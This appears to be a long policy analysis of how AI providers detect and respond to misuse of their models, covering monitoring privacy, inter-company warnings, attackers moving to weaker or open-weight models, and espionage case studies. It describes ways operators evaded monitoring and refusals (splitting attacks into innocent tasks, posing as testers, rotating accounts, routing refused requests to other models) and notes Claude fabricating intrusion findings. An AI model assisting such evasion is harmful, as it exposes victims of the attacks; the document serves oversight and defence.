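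Two techniques could give stronger evidence. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a computer, where the hardware encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there:

1. The hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip.
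3. The customer checks the signature, then compares the hash with that of a version it or an auditor has inspected.
4. If they match, the customer's system releases the decryption key to that program.

If the program can output only a type and a severity, the customer has good reason to believe that employees can't use it to read the text. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspected the program. Every software update changes the hash, so somebody has to inspect each new version.

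OpenAI has at least explored this approach. In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads the company's Private Stack team, proposes using confidential computing and remote attestation to make guarantees that outsiders can audit. The abstract lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. Neither company's launch announcement says that its monitoring system uses either technique.

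The Next Web noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check the company's central claim, that the system finds patterns without any employee reading the text. A white paper can describe the design, but customers would also need attestation or an independent audit to know that the running system matches it. Gogia also thinks that the architecture is feasible and that verifying it is the hard part.

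### Contesting a flag

Suppose OpenAI restricts a security-testing firm after a high-severity alert. The firm can find the conversation in its own storage and send it to OpenAI with the client's signed permission. That could resolve the case, but the firm would give up some of the privacy it had asked for. A law firm might not be able to share the conversation at all if it was privileged. It could describe the work in general terms, but OpenAI couldn't check that description against the text.

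EFS avoids some of these disputes because the customer, rather than Anthropic, reviews the flag. The customer may already have staff cleared to read legal or medical material, while Anthropic's staff are not. But the customer also has a reason to dismiss a flag that would interrupt its business or embarrass it.

Reviewing flags also takes staff time. If the monitor flagged one in 2,000 of the chatbot company's 40,000 daily requests, it would produce 20 flags a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take more than three hours. Customers can't tell from either company's announcement whether to expect 20 flags a day or one a month, because neither gives a false positive rate. Gogia concludes that zero data retention moves the work of investigation to the customer.

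### Privacy and security

Monitoring can compromise privacy even if everyone at the provider behaves well. A hospital's prompts may describe patients who never agreed to let an AI company hold their records. A thief might steal any stored copy, or a court might demand it. The Next Web adds that the EU's data-protection law and the rules for health and financial records would make it awkward for European customers to approve retention by the provider.

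False alarms make this worse. In the invented example with 10 million sessions, about 99% of the sessions the first detector flagged were legitimate, so a provider that kept all the flagged text for two years would mostly be storing innocent people's conversations. It is unclear how Anthropic's two-year exception, which applies "even with ZDR", fits with the promise that no copy remains under EFS.

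A provider that monitors for cyberattacks and biological weapons today could monitor for other things later, and a customer that depends on the model may have little power to refuse. Customer-held keys offer some protection because the customer can withdraw them, but it might then lose access to the model.

The security case also concerns people who had no say in how Claude's customers stored their data, such as those whose political opinions the GTG-50029 activist stole. A provider that discards each request after a single check is much less likely to recognise such a campaign, and may be unable to work out afterwards whom it harmed. Thieves would also have reason to prefer the API keys of customers whose providers keep no record.

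A provider can meet many of the privacy objections by leaving the text with the customer, limiting which records the monitor reads and letting outsiders verify its software. It can do all of this and still detect a thief who uses one company's key for weeks. Catching the same thief across ten companies requires some information to leave each company's log, and customers can't judge whether that is reasonable until providers specify what the information would be.

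## Do warnings reach other providers, and do attackers simply move?

An attacker who spreads work over several customers' keys can also spread it over several providers. Each provider then has only part of the evidence, and an attacker banned by one may move to another. A warning can help the next provider if it describes something recognisable in that provider's own traffic.

### What is worth passing on

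| Evidence | When it goes stale | Whom it may wrongly identify |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | When the attacker changes proxy or server, often within days | Others who use the same VPN or home connection |
| Payment fingerprint (a scrambled card number) | When the attacker changes cards | The owner of a stolen card |
| Malware hash | When the attacker rebuilds the file | Almost nobody |
| Prompt template | When the attacker rewrites it | People who use the same public template |
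| Account pattern, such as how accounts sign up | When the attacker changes supplier or software | Customers who sign up in a similar way |
| Description of a method | When the attacker changes how they work | Security testers who work the same way |

A malware hash identifies one exact file, so a match is almost never a coincidence, but changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. Anthropic reports that GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group mentioned earlier, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until it was no longer detected. Hashes of such files could be out of date before another company received them.

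Network addresses have the opposite problem, because many people can share one. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit in two Chinese surveillance cases. Suppose 2,000 customers of a second provider use an exit like that, and two of them belong to the operation. Blocking the address would cut off 1,998 innocent customers. If the warning also included a prompt template that only one innocent customer in 1,000 would match, the second provider would have about four accounts to examine, including the two that belong to the operation.

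Attackers can keep using the same prompt template when they switch accounts. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, using a script that requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for an image generator each time. Claude doesn't generate images, so Anthropic thinks the image prompts probably went to other companies' models. Those companies could look for the format without knowing anything about the 29 accounts.

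Stolen credentials need more care. If a thief is using a hospital's key, a warning that names the account names the hospital.

Describing an attacker's method avoids most of these problems, but the recipient has to build its own detector. For example, one Iranian malware developer made ten openly malicious requests and was refused nine times, then had more success by splitting the work into small web-development jobs. Another provider could test its safeguards against that approach but couldn't add it to a blocklist.

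### Who tells whom

Anyone can read a published threat report, including attackers, and it may come out months after the operations it describes were disrupted. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes operations that the company disrupted as early as December 2025. For the network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published only the infrastructure that it believed the operators controlled. It told Apple and Google privately how the apps evaded store review.

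Direct notices between companies can be faster and more specific. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, and the tip led Anthropic to find and ban an account that was writing Kenyan political posts in batches of exactly 50, made to look like spontaneous public opinion. The posts had reached few if any real people.

The main standing channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are now members too. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes. It covers three categories:

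- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as likely attackers and technical signs of their activity
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and used them to improve their safeguards. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring. The Forum gives no figures for how many warnings members sent, how quickly they arrived or how many led to bans.

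In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would also use the Frontier Model Forum to share evidence of Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published that February, explains that such evidence is hard to interpret because honest researchers make some of the same requests as people copying models. Both may ask a model for step-by-step reasoning, have it criticise a draft argument or get it to grade other models' answers.

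A warning sent through the Forum currently reaches only six companies. None of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude is a member, and attackers can use these companies' models too. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other AI developers and to explore sharing it with governments.

Cloud companies can shut down the servers attackers rent, as well as their AI accounts, if someone tells them about the misuse. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten machines rented from Amazon to search Android apps for credentials, and the dating-app operators ran their back end on Google Cloud.

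Security firms often see a different part of an attack than AI providers do. A security firm can see malware arriving on victims' computers, while an AI provider may see the attacker building it. GTG-20006, for example, broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to malware. Microsoft's threat researchers had described that technique in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report.

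Governments receive warnings through several routes. The Forum's executive director described some of them to the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Developers have voluntary contacts with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, and industries such as energy and banking have centres for sharing threat information. Meserole wants governments to strengthen these channels instead of creating new ones.

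### What the law requires and discourages

Sharing between AI companies is mostly voluntary, and where the law requires reports, they generally go to governments. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a provider to warn its competitors. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an ordinary data theft wouldn't count.

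The Forum warns against letting voluntary sharing trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. It also says that legal uncertainty and fear of liability discourage sharing.

Part of that uncertainty concerns privacy. European data-protection law usually treats customer records, and often network addresses, as personal data. It accepts network security and fraud prevention as legitimate reasons to process such data, but only as far as necessary. A provider could therefore justify sharing the address of an attacker's server much more easily than sharing a customer's full conversations.

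The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of cyberattacks if they first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Congress wrote it years before companies sold services like ChatGPT, so its coverage of prompts is less clear. The law's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress then extended it temporarily.

Competing providers that agree to exclude a customer may be organising an illegal boycott under competition law. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Even so, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows AI companies to share, and on whether the public could obtain what they tell the government. A provider probably faces less legal risk if it shares evidence and lets each recipient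 decide whom to ban.

### One operation, several models

Some operators use several models because each is suited to a different job. The dating-app studio had Claude write about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. It also hired people for video calls, and a small model from another company suggested replies for them to send. A third model made the profile pictures. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found, and each could then examine its own part of the operation.

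Other operators switch models to get around refusals. Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists that used a competitor's model for biology requests Claude would refuse. Its developer later tested the software with prompts that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and warned the other AI companies affected, but the operator returned within days.

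A refusal may not stop an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers, so it probably didn't depend much on any single provider.

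### Moving to weaker safeguards

The best-documented case of displacement comes from Zhipu, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. Zhipu wanted to improve GLM-5.3's hacking ability before releasing it, so its researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice puzzles and tried to collect solutions from Fable. The researchers gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled so many of the results.

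They then collected solutions from another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, mainly to grade them. Anthropic says they chose these two models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but it also reports that one of the models Zhipu turned to was its own older model.

A bird-flu researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude made a similar move. Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, when Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave only limited help. Pushing attackers to weaker models can therefore reduce harm even when they keep working.

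To see how much one provider's safeguards can achieve, suppose an attacker can choose among three models, each scored out of 100 for hacking ability.

| Model | Full ability | Ability the attacker can actually use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A, strong safeguards | 100 | 40 |
| Provider B, weak safeguards | 85 | 80 |
| Downloadable model | 70 | 70 |

The attacker will choose B and get 80. A's safeguards keep the attacker from getting 100, but tightening them further would not lower the 80. If a warning from A led B to cut its usable ability to 40, the attacker would move to the downloadable model and get 70, which neither provider could reduce.

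### Models that nobody watches

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. No provider sees the requests, and users can remove the safeguards. The developer can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared scores on an index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

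Government tests give similar figures. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, downloadable since November, roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks. Kimi refused none of the hacking tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that a successful attack cost about $42 to run.

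Earlier open-weight models had weak safeguards too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but outside tests of the previous version, GLM-5.2, also suggest weak safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, and the non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

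A ban can also come too late, after the operator has used a closed model to build something that runs without that model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on a local model, so it kept running after Anthropic's ban ended the design work.

### Delay or head start?

Many security specialists think that restricting closed models can only delay attackers. The cybersecurity newsletter *Risky Business* made this case in June 2026 in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. On this view, anyone will be able to do privately in about six months what a provider blocks today.

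Anthropic responds that defenders can use the delay. Through Project Glasswing, it first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complex attacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. This head start came from restricting access rather than from monitoring. Monitoring helps when a provider sells a strong model to the public, as Anthropic does with Fable.

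How much a delay helps defenders depends on how quickly they fix the flaws they find. Suppose attackers get a comparable model after six months. If defenders fix half the remaining flaws every three months, 25% will still be open by then, compared with 71% if fixing half takes a year.

Fixes can also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A head start therefore helps much less if updates reach users slowly.

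Some people called October 2026 "Black October" after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which were an early test for defenders. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, noted reports that emergency responders were strained, but took their rush to patch as a sign that the system was working.

Attackers' behaviour suggests that they still value the strongest closed models. The operator of the biology platform kept returning to Claude even though it could use other models, and GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased model. Capability may not be the only attraction, since stolen access also saves attackers from paying for computing.

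Each improvement in closed models also renews the head start, as long as the gap holds, so attackers who depend on downloadable models stay roughly half a year behind. Copying campaigns threaten this advantage because they can transfer a closed model's abilities without its safeguards. By moving to a less protected model, Zhipu may have shortened the head start for every defender, including those protected by Fable's stricter safeguards.

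Half a year matters most to organisations that can find and fix flaws quickly. Meserole warns that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government often have weak defences and outdated systems. Keeping the newest model from an attacker does little for a rural clinic running unpatched software if the attacker can already break in with an older one.

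## How much misuse does monitoring catch, and how soon?

Attackers have more reason to move to unmonitored models if providers usually catch them early. Most public evidence on how often that happens comes from providers' own reports of operations they stopped. Three espionage cases published by Anthropic show what we can learn from such reports.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the campaign mentioned earlier, in which attackers split their work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

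The operators chose the targets and told Claude they were testing defences for legitimate security firms. Their software then had Claude look for weaknesses, write attacks, try stolen credentials and sort stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. By then the group had broken into some of its targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of these intrusions. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and some of the organisations affected. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told a U.S. House hearing that the group had also used a sophisticated network to evade the company's detection.

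Ten days is fast for an investigation, but in Anthropic's examples Claude took only one to four hours to get from scanning a target to gaining a foothold, and two to six hours to extract and analyse a database. Attackers using an account that investigators identified only on the tenth day would have had time for many such thefts. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term use. Banning the group from Claude wouldn't remove those teams from the networks.

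Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no network addresses, malware hashes or other traces that a security firm could look for in its own records, although the company may have shared some privately. Anthropic says it based the 80% to 90% figure on the tempo, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't show the calculation.

MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attacks, is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible and calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor. Its entry otherwise follows Anthropic's report closely, so it adds little independent confirmation. Some retellings go further than Anthropic's report. Rob T. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes about 30 US targets, while Anthropic mentions several countries. At the House hearing, Representative Josh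 Brecheen said the attack showed that such campaigns need "little to no human interaction", although Anthropic estimated that people did 10% to 20% of the work.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting credentials that didn't work. This slowed the attackers down, but also complicates investigations based on API traffic, because the logs can include Claude's reports of break-ins that never happened. Anthropic apparently allowed for this, since it counts only the intrusions it could validate.

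### GTG-20006

The Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 did far more documented damage. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators built automated workflows around Claude for phishing, running malware and stealing data, and stepped in mainly to refine them.

The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took email from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. From a North African government authority, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half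 a million companies. Claude helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material.

Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. It doesn't say when the group started using Claude, what led Anthropic to the accounts or how long the group kept its access. Microsoft's earlier description of the group's hotel Wi-Fi technique might have helped Anthropic find the accounts, but Anthropic might equally have known about them already.

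### GTG-10007

GTG-10007, the espionage group that kept its AI agents working around the clock, was probably based in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Two of its members were undergraduates. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

The group used Claude to break into systems, survey foreign governments' networks, develop malware and look for unknown software flaws. A lead agent divided the work among many other agents, and saved notes let each session continue from the last. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and one of its workflows identified more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in one month.

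The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, gained the ability to change a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic also says the operators directed their hands-on efforts only at victims in China, which makes the group's purpose harder to judge.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. The bans stopped the group from using those accounts to find more flaws, but it could still use the attacks it had already built.

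| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 | GTG-10007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | Roughly 30 | More than 20 | Roughly 50 |
| Known harm | A handful of confirmed intrusions | Email from at least eight organisations, drone technology, identity records | Student and citizen data, access to a retailer's live systems, new attack tools |
| First misuse | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
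| First detection | Mid-September 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What revealed it | Sustained activity | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Time from detection to bans | Up to about ten days | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Response | Bans, notices to victims and authorities, better classifiers | Disruption by unspecified means, stronger safeguards, shared intelligence | Bans, extra monitoring |

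Without a date for the first misuse, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how long any of these groups worked undetected. MITRE dates the GTG-1002 campaign to September 2025, but it may have taken that month from Anthropic's detection of the campaign, which was also in September. If the campaign did start that month, it ran for at most about two weeks before Anthropic detected it.

The best clue to a delay in stopping misuse comes from a propaganda case. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic dates the first signs of coordination to 11 September 2025, when the sites published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other. The company's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the agency seems to have kept its access for at least eleven more weeks. Anthropic may have recognised the signs only in hindsight,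 in which case it didn't knowingly let the agency continue.

### Successes without a denominator

A detection rate is the share of all misuse operations that a provider catches. Published cases include only operations that were caught, so the rate can't be calculated from them. If a provider caught 40 operations, that could be 80% of 50 or 4% of 1,000.

Providers also publish only some of what they catch. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by a German research institute, lists 37 groups from Anthropic's September report and leaves out at least two, including GTG-20006. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and one group can use thousands of accounts, but the published cases are clearly a tiny selection. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones.

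This selection can make monitoring look better or worse than it is. Providers have little reason to publicise attacks that they learned about from the victims. But attackers whom software bans after a few requests don't make notable cases either, so the published operations may be unusually large and slow to be detected.

Providers also find some misuse through tips from outsiders. In its September report, Anthropic describes how it found each of nine propaganda operations. It found two through the outside tips described earlier and attributes the other seven to its own detections or investigations, some of which may have drawn on public information. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish how much providers depend on tips, and Anthropic doesn't give the same information for the report's cyberattack cases.

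### Why no attackers on the strongest models?

Anthropic says that only one misuse case in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. It was a case of copying, probably Zhipu's attempt to collect hacking solutions from Fable. The attackers in the other cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

Anthropic points to the safeguards on its strongest models. Zhipu fell back on less protected models, which is good evidence that the safeguards deter some people. Restricted access probably explains most of the result for Mythos.

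Fable had also been on the market for only a short time. Because of its June launch and the 18-day suspension, customers could use it for little more than two of the nine months in the report. Suppose Anthropic publishes ten cyberattack cases in nine months, spread evenly, and a third of attackers would choose Fable if it were as easy to misuse as the other models. The expected number of Fable cases in two months is

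10 × 2/9 × 1/3 ≈ 0.74

If the cases are independent, there is a 48% chance of seeing none even if the safeguards didn't help. Investigations also take time, so some misuse from July and August might not have appeared in a September report.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. This is less likely, though still possible, because investigators had a better record of Fable traffic under the 30-day retention rule than they had for some customers of older models. An attacker who selected Fable might also appear in the records as an Opus user, because Fable passes suspicious requests to an older Opus model. Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing the number of confirmed cases per million sessions for each model, with redirected requests counted separately.

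### Five to seven per cent of revenue

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public. In it, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers revenue from before Anthropic restricted or closed those customers' accounts.

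Anthropic repeated the estimate in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for the nine months as $33.242 billion, so 5% to 7% is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the filing carries the standard warning that the securities regulator has not judged its accuracy.

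A violation here means any use of Anthropic's products that breaches its usage policies or commercial terms, which is a much broader category than offensive use. The commercial terms also restrict copying Anthropic's models and reselling access, for example, and the filing doesn't identify the customers. Even at a dollar per exchange, which is probably far too high, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would account for less than a tenth of the lower figure, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. The estimate doesn't measure the share of Claude's use that goes into cyberattacks.

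The estimate also leaves out customers whom Anthropic hasn't caught. The company says the estimate may change as better monitoring uncovers older activity. It also expects the share to shrink because it expanded detection and enforcement in August and September. A lower share next year could mean that fewer customers were breaking the rules, that Anthropic was stopping them sooner, or that it was missing more of them.

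Enforcing its rules conflicts with Anthropic's financial incentives, because it records revenue as it provides the service, and a customer who breaks the rules adds to its sales until it acts. The company has told investors that stricter enforcement may reduce revenue and growth. It gave this warning when growth had slowed and it had returned to an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If rule-breakers brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the third quarter as well, their share was worth about $850 million to $1.2 billion.

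Losing that revenue would reduce profits by less than the full amount, because serving these customers costs money. Anthropic rents expensive short-term computing capacity when demand exceeds what it has arranged in advance, so banning some heavy users might even save money. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of shareholders.

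Anthropic's incentive to stop misuse probably varies with the kind of misuse. A company that copies Claude may become a competitor, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to stop it. When an attacker uses Claude to rob a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Investors can't tell from the 5% to 7% figure how quickly Anthropic acts in either case.

### Estimating the cases nobody caught

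Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A provider could do something similar by comparing its own detections with tips from outsiders. The estimated number of campaigns is

N = (I × T) / B

Here, I is the number of campaigns the provider detected itself, T is the number outsiders reported, and B is the number on both lists.

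Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider detected 60 campaigns in a year and outsiders reported 20, of which the provider had independently found 12, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all campaigns, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 68 different campaigns, so both the provider and outsiders would have missed the other 32.

The estimate is rough because there are so few tips. Chance variation in the 12 out of 20 means the total could be anywhere from about 77 to 155.

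The calculation also assumes that the two routes are independent, meaning that a campaign outsiders notice is no more or less likely than any other to trigger the provider's own detection. This is doubtful, because a noisy campaign that hits fifty companies is easier for both outsiders and the provider to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If outsiders mostly report campaigns that the provider has not stopped, the overlap could instead be too small and the estimate too high.

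Independence fails completely for campaigns that neither route can detect. If the example included 200 such campaigns in addition to the original 100, all three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 100.

To try this, a provider would have to record every credible tip, including tips about campaigns it already knew of. The two tip-offs about propaganda that Anthropic received can't be used this way, because Anthropic published them as the starting points of cases, not as part of a full list.

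### What would measure performance

A provider can estimate its detection rate without knowing the total amount of misuse by planting test campaigns. It hires testers to carry out realistic attacks on practice systems through ordinary accounts, without telling its investigators. If the testers run 20 campaigns and the provider catches 14, its estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Classifier tests usually measure one safeguard at a time, but planted campaigns also test whether anybody reads the alert and closes the right accounts. The result still depends on how closely the testers resemble real attackers, so they should include patient ones who use several accounts and customers' API keys (with the customers' permission).

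Every published case should state the time from first misuse to action. Providers would also need to report their longest delays as well as the average. Suppose a provider stops nine campaigns after three days each, while a tenth goes unnoticed for 200 days. Its average delay appears to be three days until it finds the tenth campaign, when the average rises to nearly 23. Short retention periods can hide such delays, because a provider that deletes text after 30 days may not be able to tell when an older campaign began.

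The number of bans overturned on appeal would show only part of the harm to honest customers, since many people don't appeal and some who do are wrongly turned down. Anthropic's 1.45 million bans in six months come to nearly 8,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 160 reviewers every day of the week, so software probably makes most of these decisions. If only 1% were wrong, that would be 14,500 bans. A provider could get a better estimate of wrongful bans by having a second team review a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody contested.

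An outside auditor could check all these figures against the provider's records. The auditor could also look for missed attacks, but reading random sessions is a poor way to find something so rare. If an auditor read 3,000 unflagged sessions and found no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. In the invented service with 10 million sessions, that would mean 10,000 offensive sessions, a hundred times the actual number. The auditor would do better to concentrate on sessions that scored just below the alarm threshold and on accounts linked to known attackers. Even this would require access to private conversations, and the provider might have none stored for customers with zero data retention.
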